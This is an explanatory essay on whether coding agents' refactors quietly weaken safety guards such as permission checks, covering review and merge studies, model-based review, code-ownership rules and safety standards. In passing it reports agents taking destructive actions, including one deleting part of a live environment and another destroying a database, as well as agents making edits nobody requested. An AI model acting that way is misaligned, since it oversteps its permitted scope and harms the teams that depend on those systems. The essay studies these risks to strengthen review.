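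The published merge rates of 61.5% and 52.4% use different denominators. Rabbi and colleagues, who reported 52.4%, included 102 pull requests that were still open. Without those, their rate is 61.8%, almost the same as the other study's.

Siddiq and colleagues also compared agents with people:

| Closed pull requests | Agents: share merged | People: share merged |
|---|---|---|
| About security | 61.5% | 79.2% |
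| Other | 77.3% | 83.5% |

Reviewers seem to take more care when an agent's change concerns security. Agents' security pull requests took a median of 3.9 hours to close, compared with about seven minutes for their other pull requests, and received an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0.

Most of the gap in merge rates disappears, however, among changes of similar size. Siddiq and colleagues used description length as a proxy for size. When an agent's description had fewer than 36 words, projects merged 86.4% of security changes and 84.6% of others. The rates were also about equal for descriptions of 36 to 69 words. Security changes did worse only when descriptions were longer, at 53.4% against 60.2%. Pull requests with descriptions under 70 words typically closed within minutes, whether or not they concerned security. A one-line rewrite of `permit` with a short description would belong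 to the group that reviewers merge most readily.

The time to close also depended on the agent and the type of change. The median security pull request from Codex closed in about four minutes. Across all agents, new security features took a median of ten hours, while changes to security settings and compliance files, which include access rules, took 52 minutes. Four minutes leaves little time for a second person to compare two versions of a guard, though a developer may have inspected the change in the agent's own interface before the pull request was opened.

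### Reasons for rejection, and weaknesses that got through

Rabbi and colleagues looked for the reasons behind all 219 rejections in their sample. Nobody gave a reason in 38.8% of cases, and another 12.3% closed after inactivity. Reviewers cited bugs or broken interfaces in 10.5%, poor design in 5.9%, failing or missing tests in 4.1% and code style in 3.7%. Only 1.8% involved explicit distrust of AI-written code. A rejection is therefore often weak evidence that the reviewer found a fault.

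The researchers also ran Semgrep, a tool that scans code for security weaknesses, on each project before and after the change. It reported at least one new weakness in 104 of the 675 pull requests. Their published percentages work out to new weaknesses in 51 of the 354 merged pull requests (14%) and 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%). Whether a change introduced a weakness that Semgrep could detect was therefore almost unrelated to whether the project merged it.

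The merged changes contained at least 57 of the 87 new cases of path traversal, in which a user can supply a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. The second guard in `may_run` is meant to stop writes outside that folder. Some findings are probably false alarms, since a maintainer may know that a path always comes from a trusted source. Semgrep, like Bandit, would miss many deleted `if` statements.

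Pull requests that changed test files had about half the odds of being merged, after the researchers accounted for factors such as the submitter's record and the number of lines added. The researchers suggest that agents' tests may be noisy or unconvincing. This is discouraging because a good test of what a guard refuses is one of the most useful things an agent could give a reviewer.

### Where the 58.2% figure comes from

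Li and colleagues counted reviews on 7,122 agent pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 500 stars, up to June 22, 2025. They found that 58.2% received no explicit review, according to *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026).

Li and colleagues found that 75.3% of human pull requests in the same repositories also had no explicit review, so by this measure, agents' changes were reviewed more often than people's.

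"No explicit review" means that neither a person nor a bot left a review on GitHub. A maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without leaving a review, so the figure doesn't measure how many changes went unread. People alone reviewed 21.8% of the agents' pull requests, and bots, sometimes together with people, reviewed another 20.1%. The share with a recorded human review is therefore between 21.8% and 41.9%.

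Even a careful review may protect only the change being reviewed. When Guo and colleagues showed three coding agents the security tests their code had failed, the agents fixed the fault 85.7% of the time. In a later session, the agents wrote the same type of vulnerability in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the failure. Asking an agent to write down what it had learned helped on variants of the same task, but had no clear effect on other tasks with the same type of flaw. These were small programming tasks rather than refactors, and all three agents used the same model, Qwen3.6. Still, a reviewer who has made an agent restore a safety check should probably look for the same mistake in the agent's later changes.

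### Why refactors are hard to review

Suppose an agent splits a 300-line file in two and loses one line of a permission check. The reviewer sees 300 deleted lines and 299 added ones. To find the missing line, the reviewer has to look for each deleted line among the added ones, and all but one will match. The sketch.dev reviewer missed a changed word in this situation.

The version-control program Git can help with the matching. Its `--color-moved` option gives moved lines a different color, so an edited line inside a moved block stands out. But the option is off by default, and unless the reviewer changes another setting, it doesn't mark moved lines whose indentation has changed, which usually happens when code moves into or out of a class. If the agent also renames the variables, Git shows most of the lines as new.

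Large pull requests make behavior changes harder for reviewers to catch. In the study by Siddiq and colleagues, agents' security pull requests touched 30 files on average. According to the same study, agents often add input validation during general cleanup, or change authentication as part of a new feature without presenting it as a security change.

Sometimes the line that behaves differently isn't in the list of changes at all. Oliveira, Gheyi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, describe a fault of this kind in Rope, a refactoring tool for Python. Here is the same fault in an invented staff list, with minus signs marking the lines that the refactor deletes:

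```
 class StaffList(list):
     def append(self, user):
         if user.approved:
             super().append(user)
-    def extend(self, users):
-        for user in users:
-            self.append(user)
```

With the custom `extend` deleted, the class uses the `extend` built into Python's lists, which adds items without calling the new `append`. A line elsewhere such as `staff.extend(applicants)` then adds everyone, approved or not. The deleted function looks redundant because it only calls `append` for each user. The reviewer doesn't see the `staff.extend` line because it hasn't changed, and the approval check in `append` is still there.

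A study by Gheyi and colleagues gives a rough measure of how often the changed code alone is not enough to judge a refactoring. They gave GPT-5.4 only the changed lines and some surrounding context from 44 refactorings in real Java projects. It classified 18 of them as impossible to judge, mostly because their correctness depended on callers or subclasses in other files. A human reviewer who saw only the same code would face the same problem.

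The word "refactor" also makes behavior changes harder to catch. It describes what the author intended, but a reviewer can easily take it as a fact about the code and check only whether the new code is tidier. The maintainer who accepted the AI-written Linux patch made a similar assumption, that a careful colleague would have mentioned a removal. When Gheyi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 draft instructions for the 44 cases, the draft included a rule against assuming that behavior is unchanged just because a change is labeled a refactor.

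None of these studies measured how much the label matters, or planted a weakened guard in a refactor and counted how many reviewers found it. An experiment could do both by giving reviewers the same change under different titles, with the guard intact in half the copies and missing from the rest. Without such a test, nobody can estimate from merge rates how many missing guards reviewers catch.

### Changes that developers later reverted

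Some evidence suggests that review can keep up with faster output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted didn't rise.

This is good evidence against widespread, obvious breakage, but much weaker evidence about guards, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. As with the hospital's permission check, users will report a guard that has become too strict but have no reason to report one that has become too loose. Debian's weak encryption keys, for example, went unnoticed for about 20 months.

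Suppose developers merge 10,000 changes and revert 200 of them, while 20 others weaken a guard without anyone noticing. The reversion rate is 2%, and it would still be 2% if 200 changes had weakened a guard unnoticed. Finding a missing guard may not change the rate either, since a developer can restore it in a new pull request without reverting the old one.

### Asking a model whether behavior changed

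An AI model can review every refactor at little cost. Gheyi and colleagues paid about $0.79 to have GPT-5.4 judge all 226 of their faulty Java refactorings. For each one, they gave the model a program of 3 to 28 lines, before and after an editor's refactoring command had damaged it, and asked whether the new version failed to compile, behaved differently or was fine.

Since every case was faulty, a model could have scored well by always reporting a fault. To prevent this, the researchers counted a report of changed behavior only if the model wrote a test that passed on one version and failed on the other. They also gave two of the models 50 correct refactorings to see how often those models raised false alarms.

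| Model | Faults identified, of 226 | Behavior changes identified, of 41 | False alarms, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 182 | 38 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 212 | 38 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 214 | 38 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 225 | 40 | not tested |

The 41 behavior changes matter most for guards, because a compiler will find the other 185 faults. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that can run on a desktop computer, did as well as GPT-5.4 on these 41 cases. A model that sees both versions of `permit` would probably notice how each one handles a missing speed.

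These results may overstate the models' ability. The bug reports are public and go back to 2005, so the models may have seen them in training. The scores also depend on settings. When the researchers turned off the usual randomness in GPT-5.4's output, it identified only 24 of the 41 behavior changes instead of 38.

False alarms matter more in daily use than in the experiment, because most real refactors are presumably correct. Suppose 10 of 1,000 refactors change behavior. A model that catches 93% of them and raises false alarms on 4% of the rest would give about 9 correct warnings and 40 false ones, and a busy reviewer might soon stop reading them. Requiring a test with each warning helps, because a computer can run the test and discard the warning if both versions behave the same. That wouldn't have removed GPT-5.4's two false alarms, because their tests did behave differently on the two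 versions. Those tests used reflection, a technique that lets a program inspect its own parts, to read a field that the comparison was supposed to ignore, so a rule against reflection would have excluded both.

Oliveira and colleagues tried a setup closer to ordinary code review. They applied Rope's refactoring commands to TextBlob, a Python library of about 3,000 lines, and gave GPT-OSS-20B only the list of changes for 217 of the results. They told the model to look for changes in output, exceptions, timing and the order of evaluation, and to assume that code outside the list was unchanged. A Python developer with ten years' experience labeled the same changes.

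The model found most of the behavior changes that the developer had marked, but it also raised false alarms. The researchers grouped and checked the warnings, then reported 13 separate bugs, and the developers responsible accepted 12. This is strong evidence that a small model can find real faults that people had overlooked in a widely used tool. It is weaker evidence about how many faults the model misses, because the developer, like the model, saw only the list of changes. If both missed a change in a distant caller's behavior, the comparison would count the model's answer as correct.

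### Whether a reviewing model shares the author's mistakes

A model that writes `speed or 0` because it assumes a missing reading means zero may find nothing wrong with the line when reviewing it. Cuadron and Gupta saw a similar effect in testing, where agents' own tests mostly confirmed the agents' existing assumptions about their code.

A coding agent and the bot that reviews its code often come from the same company. Li and colleagues found that Copilot's review bot wrote 91.0% of the bot reviews on pull requests by Copilot's coding agent, and Cursor's bot wrote 53.8% of those on Cursor's pull requests. They warn that such a bot may overlook errors that don't fit its built-in assumptions.

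The results from Gheyi and colleagues suggest that different models tend to make different mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each missed 3 of the 41 behavior changes, and no two missed the same one. Gemini missed only one, which GPT-5.4 also missed.

Switching models also recovered more faults than rerunning the same model. GPT-5.4 failed on 14 of the 226 cases in its first run. It solved 8 of those at least once in four more runs, while a single run of Claude solved 12 and a single run of the much weaker GPT-OSS-20B solved 13. In one case, a line called a function on a plain number, which Java doesn't allow. GPT-5.4 approved it in all five runs, while GPT-OSS-20B rejected it in all five of its own.

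Most of those 14 were compilation errors. Editor commands had produced all of the faulty code, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model approves its own faulty refactors. It does give teams a reason to have a different company's model review an agent's refactors, and to ask that model for a test along with its verdict. The tests that Gheyi and colleagues used to confirm the 41 behavior changes averaged 15 lines, which a person can check much more easily than a pull request that touches 30 files.

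## Should safety enforcement code be reviewed more strictly?

A company that requires one approval for every pull request could require more for a change to `permit`, such as a second approval from the team responsible for the machine's safety, or a comparison with the old version. The argument for this assumes that a weakened guard can do far more damage than an ordinary bug, and that it stays hidden until the rare event the guard exists for. It also assumes that ordinary tests seldom trigger refusals, that a team can tell enforcement code from other code, and that extra review catches enough weakened guards to justify the time it takes. Each assumption holds for only some guards, so the argument supports extra review for only part of a company's enforcement code.

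### Damage, and how long it stays hidden

Whether code enforces something is a poor guide to how much is at stake. If `permit` loses its guard against a missing speed reading, someone could lose a hand, whereas a company whose website loses its limit on newsletter sign-ups collects some junk addresses. Ordinary bugs can also be expensive. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in an outage of its shopping site on March 5, 2026, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

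Safety engineers grade software by the harm its failure could do. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has five levels, from A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. A company could grade its safety enforcement code the same way and reserve extra review for the code whose failure could do the most harm.

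Monitoring can catch some weakened safety checks quickly. A login page rejects mistyped passwords all day. If a refactor makes it accept any password, the number of rejections drops to zero, and an automatic alarm on that number would reveal the fault within hours. For a check that rejects input this often, the alarm is probably more useful than a second reviewer.

The check in `permit` for missing sensor readings may go years without refusing anything, so nobody would notice if it were removed. Suppose the sensor fails about once in ten years, and two years pass before anyone rereads the code and sees that the check is gone. The chance that the sensor fails in that time is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%.

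### Missing tests

The benchmarks showed that agents rarely test what a function should refuse, and people's test suites often have the same gap. This is at least as good a reason to write the missing tests as to add reviewers, because a test for a dead sensor runs on every later change, while a reviewer has to notice the problem each time.

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends that people write the tests for authentication, authorization and input validation by hand, and include inputs that should be rejected, such as expired login tokens and malformed data. It also recommends an automatic warning when an agent's pull request deletes a test or reduces the number of assertions. If an agent writes both security-critical code and its tests, OWASP recommends that someone else verify both.

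### Guards outside the marked folder

A team can mark enforcement code by its location. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS assigns folders to people:

```
/safety/     @machine-safety-team
/auth/       @security-team
/.github/    @security-team
```

The team can then block a merge until an owner of each changed file approves it. The last line covers the folder that holds the CODEOWNERS file, so an agent can't change the owners without approval. Large open-source projects have similar arrangements, such as the Linux kernel's MAINTAINERS file and the OWNERS files in the folders of Google's Chromium browser project. OWASP recommends CODEOWNERS rules for build settings, deployment scripts and the instruction files that steer agents. A team would have to add its permission checks and interlocks to that list.

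Safety often depends on code that people wouldn't think to mark as safety code. Suppose `permit` is in `/safety/`, and an agent tidies the sensor driver in `/drivers/` so that it returns `reading or 0` instead of `reading`. Because `permit` hasn't changed, its owners aren't asked to approve the edit, but a dead sensor now reads as 0 and the machine moves. The calling code that decides whether a crash counts as a refusal may also be outside `/safety/`.

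In aviation, the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) recommends that engineers examine the components a change affects as well as those it edits. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) warns, however, that a change can invalidate safety evidence in ways that aren't obvious, and that developers traditionally look for these effects by hand.

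A folder rule is still useful because many changes to guards happen in the guards' own files. To cover the rest, a team can disconnect a simulated sensor and check that the machine stays still. This tests the whole path from sensor to motor, so it would catch the faulty driver no matter which folder it was in.

### When extra review pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that a change weakens a guard and gets past the checks already in place. Let *m* be the share of those changes that the extra review catches, *L* the average loss from one that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of the extra review for each change. The review saves *p* × *m* × *L* per change on average, so it pays when

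*p* × *m* × *L* > *c*.

With illustrative values of *p* = 1%, *m* = 50% and *c* = $200, the company spends $200,000 on extra review over 1,000 changes. Ten of the changes weaken a guard, and the review stops five of them, at a cost of $40,000 each. The review therefore pays for itself only if the average loss from a weakened guard exceeds $40,000.

*L* has to account for the chance that the weakened guard never matters. If a machine accident costs $500,000 and the sensor has an 18% chance of failing while the guard is missing, *L* is about $90,000, and the review is worth its price. If someone would have found the fault within a month anyway, that chance falls to about 0.8% and *L* to about $4,000, so the review costs more than it saves.

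There is more evidence about *c* than about the other three numbers. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) reports how 14 engineers at a maker of industrial control systems described the analysis they do before committing a change. They fill in a form with about a dozen questions, such as which modules the change touches and which tests they need to rerun. Two engineers said the average analysis takes less than an hour, three said one to two hours, four said four to six hours, and three said one to two days.

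At an assumed $100 an hour, $200 pays for two hours of analysis. Four to six hours would cost $400 to $600 and raise the break-even loss to between $80,000 and $120,000. The extra cost may be lower, since one senior developer said the exploratory work would take almost as long without the form. Coding agents, which came after the interviews, could also do some of the searching now.

Only rough stand-ins exist for *p*. GPT-4o changed the behavior of 9% of the short functions it simplified, and Claude Opus 5.5 broke a passing test on roughly 1.3% of requests. Neither figure is specific to weakened guards, and both include faults that a team's ordinary tests would catch. The 1% assumed for *p* could easily be ten times too high or too low. If *p* is 0.1%, the break-even loss rises to $400,000.

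There is no good figure for *m* either, because the studies of human review did not test how many deliberately weakened guards reviewers catch. *L* depends on the system, and the company that runs the system can best estimate *L* from accident costs, fines and repair bills.

The formula also leaves out delay. If a broken guard's repair has to wait three days for a second approver, the extra review prolongs the danger. A team can avoid this by letting urgent repairs merge with one approval and doing the extra review afterwards.

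### More readers or better checks

A rule that requires two approvals doesn't guarantee that two people read the change. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous Amazon engineer says people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's impression, but senior developers, who are best able to review code, also seem to be busy already with AI's mistakes. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers.

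People who work on safety-critical software can lack the motivation for careful analysis too. When Borg and colleagues asked the control-system engineers what made impact analysis difficult, the most common general answer was motivation, because they struggled to see why the analysis was worth doing. One developer said that even a quick form takes an hour or two "if you fill it in honestly, without copy-paste", which suggests that some people do copy and paste. Another wasn't sure whether his own answers were true.

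The value of *m* therefore probably depends on how often the rule applies. An owner who gets two changes to `permit` a month can work through each one case by case. With 40 a day, the same owner will start approving them without checking. This is another reason to limit extra review to the guards whose failure could do the most damage.

Automatic comparison can be a better use of the money. Suppose running the old and new versions side by side costs $20 per change, including a few minutes of someone's time, and catches 90% of the weakened guards. With *p* still at 1%, the comparison pays for itself if the average loss exceeds about $2,200. It leaves 0.1% of changes with an undetected weakened guard. Adding a second reviewer who costs $200 per change and catches half of those would pay for itself only if the average loss exceeded $400,000.

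These numbers are also illustrative, and they favor the comparison in two ways. They leave out the cost of building the comparison, which could take days for a guard that reads databases or moves machinery. If setup costs $2,000 and the guard changes only ten times before someone replaces it, that adds $200 per change. They are also based on the assumption that the reviewer is no better at finding what the comparison misses than at finding other problems. But a person who knows the machine may be the only one who notices that the generated inputs never include a dead sensor. An hour of that person's time is probably more useful for reviewing the list of inputs than for reading the refactored code.

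### Whether AI authorship should matter

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would tighten code review. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an internal email that reportedly said junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It also said that only one of the recent outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

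The internal documents leave some doubt about that account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document written for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and the second didn't. Documents that CNBC obtained proposed "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

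That friction would last 90 days, Canadian Occupational Safety reports, and would require engineers changing any of about 335 critical systems, such as ordering and payments, to get additional approvals, write more documentation and pass automated reliability checks. These requirements are compatible with Amazon's denial because they apply whether or not an engineer used AI. None of these accounts covers whether the requirements reduced outages. After the December 2025 incident in which Kiro deleted part of a live environment, Amazon also made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, and said any developer tool can run into misconfigured access controls.

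There are good reasons to base the rule on the code rather than on who wrote it. People caused the Debian and Apple failures without help from AI. Authorship is also hard to establish, as the Snowflake case showed, and a rule that makes AI-assisted changes slower to merge gives engineers a reason to delete the line that names the AI. Even if everyone obeyed such a rule, it could lead to stricter review of the wrong changes. Ferdous and colleagues found potentially breaking changes in 11.3% of agents' pull requests and 21.2% of people's, although the human pull requests were much larger.

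But knowing that AI wrote a change can help a reviewer. The maintainer who accepted the AI-written Linux patch said he would have read it more critically if he had known its origin. Agents may retype the code they move, so a reviewer who knows that an agent wrote the change can compare moved blocks word by word. Ferdous and colleagues also recommend stricter review of agents' maintenance work, including refactoring. A sensible compromise is to give changes to more important guards more review, and to require authors to disclose AI use so that reviewers know which mistakes to look for.

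### What safety standards already require

Companies that build certified safety systems already review changes more strictly than most. Under IEC 61508, as Borg and colleagues quote it, engineers who modify safety software must determine which modules the change affects and which earlier safety work they have to repeat. The quoted rule makes no exception for changes that are supposed to preserve behavior, so an agent's cleanup of `permit` would need this analysis too. At the company in the interviews, the completed analysis forms become part of the safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. An external assessor then examines the safety case.

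For aircraft software, the FAA recommends as best practice, but does not require, that the analysis also cover changes in tools, including a new version of a tool or a new way of using it. A team that starts using a coding agent or moves to a newer model would therefore have a change to analyze before the agent edits a guard. According to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, DO-178C lists objectives that require independence, meaning that someone other than the author has to do the checking.

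ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, also requires impact analysis for changes, as well as a test similar to the side-by-side test. Car engineers often draw a control system as a diagram and use a tool to generate the code from it. According to MISRA (2025), a consortium that publishes coding rules for critical systems, engineers must then run the diagram and the code on the same test cases and confirm that the results are comparable. In a refactor, the old code could take the place of the diagram. However, the requirement predates language models that could write code, and MISRA discusses it only for this older kind of generator.

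The standards also regulate tools. IEC 61508 puts them in three classes, which UL (2024) summarizes in a set of slides. T1 includes plain text editors, T2 covers test or analysis tools that could fail to reveal a fault, and T3 covers tools whose output can end up in the running program, such as compilers. A coding agent that edits `permit` seems to fit T3, since its mistakes can go straight into the product.

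A compiler maker can produce evidence that a fixed version of the compiler works correctly, but this is much harder for an agent that may write different code each time. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European aviation regulator proposes that an AI tool may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is fit for its job, if someone fully and independently verifies its output (EASA, 2026). If people rely on unverified output, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. By that logic, a team could let an unqualified agent refactor a guard as long as the team verified, by proof or thorough testing, that the new version behaves like the old one. A four-minute approval would hardly count as full verification, and EASA warns in the same paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

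Detailed rules for AI coding tools are still being written. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027. A draft of its software part, published by BSI, Britain's standards body, refers readers to separate documents on AI, including the ISO 22440 series. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, a June 2026 presentation, lists a draft ISO 22440 appendix on how to classify and qualify AI tools. For now, MISRA holds code from language models to the same standard as human-written code, according to Parasoft, which sells tools for checking compliance with MISRA's rules.

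Most of the permission checks and rate limits in this debate fall outside these standards. Web companies don't certify their login code to IEC 61508, so they have to choose their own rules.

### Five policies compared

The table applies five possible policies to three faulty changes. In the first, an agent asked to simplify `permit` writes `speed or 0`. In the second, a pull request called "Add CSV export" also condenses a permission check and drops a refusal. In the third, an agent asked to tidy the sensor driver, which is outside the marked folder, makes it report a missing reading as 0.

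| Policy | Rewritten `permit` | "Add CSV export" | Sensor driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required approvers by file path | Owner may catch it | Owner has to look, and may catch it | No effect |
| No refactoring mixed with other changes | No effect | Puts the refactor in its own pull request | No effect |
| Exemption from complexity limits | Removes one motive | Removes one motive | No effect |
| Mandatory comparison with the old version | Catches it if the inputs include a missing reading | Catches it if the inputs trigger the lost refusal | Catches it only if the driver is part of the test |
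| Ban on agent edits to guards | Prevents it | Prevents it | No effect |

**Required approvers** are easy to set up, and they bring in someone who knows why the guard exists. But even that person can miss a removal, as the Linux maintainer did. An agent can also move a guard to a folder that has no owner. The original folder's owner would probably have to approve the move, but not later edits in the new folder.

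**Separating refactors from other work** makes it easier to see when a guard no longer refuses something it should, because any change in behavior is then a mistake. OWASP calls unrequested edits the most common way that review of agents' work fails, though it gives no figures. A script can warn when a pull request changes both a guard and other files, but it shouldn't always block the merge, because renaming a function such as `permit` requires editing every file that calls it.

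**An exemption from complexity limits** stops tools like Richardson's commit script from forcing an agent to rewrite a guard it had no other reason to touch. However, guards may become harder to read, and Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* notes that simplicity is one of the 16 desirable properties of safety software in IEC 61508. A team can keep the complexity warning and send it to the guard's owner, who can decide whether a cleanup is worth the risk. The exemption also doesn't stop other rules from prompting a rewrite, such as the type check that flags a missing speed.

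**A mandatory comparison** is the only one of the five options that examines what the new code does. It should run whenever a guard or its inputs change, whatever the pull request's title. When a pull request is meant to change the policy, the approver can use the comparison to list the actions that the new version permits and the old one refused, and check that list against the policy decision. For a guard like `permit`, which is short and has no side effects, a comparison plus one owner who reads the mismatches is probably the option with the most benefit for the effort.

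**A ban on agent edits** is easy to explain and partly enforceable, because some agents can be restricted to certain folders in their settings. But people still make mistakes in guards, and a developer can paste in code from a chatbot. A ban also gives up the agent's help with improving the guards. Teams that adopt a ban could still let agents write tests and proofs about the guards, which a computer can check. The ban makes most sense for guards buried in code that controls machinery or transfers money, where nobody can yet safely run two versions to compare them. Once a person has separated the guard's decision from the action it triggers, the team can compare versions and reconsider the ban.
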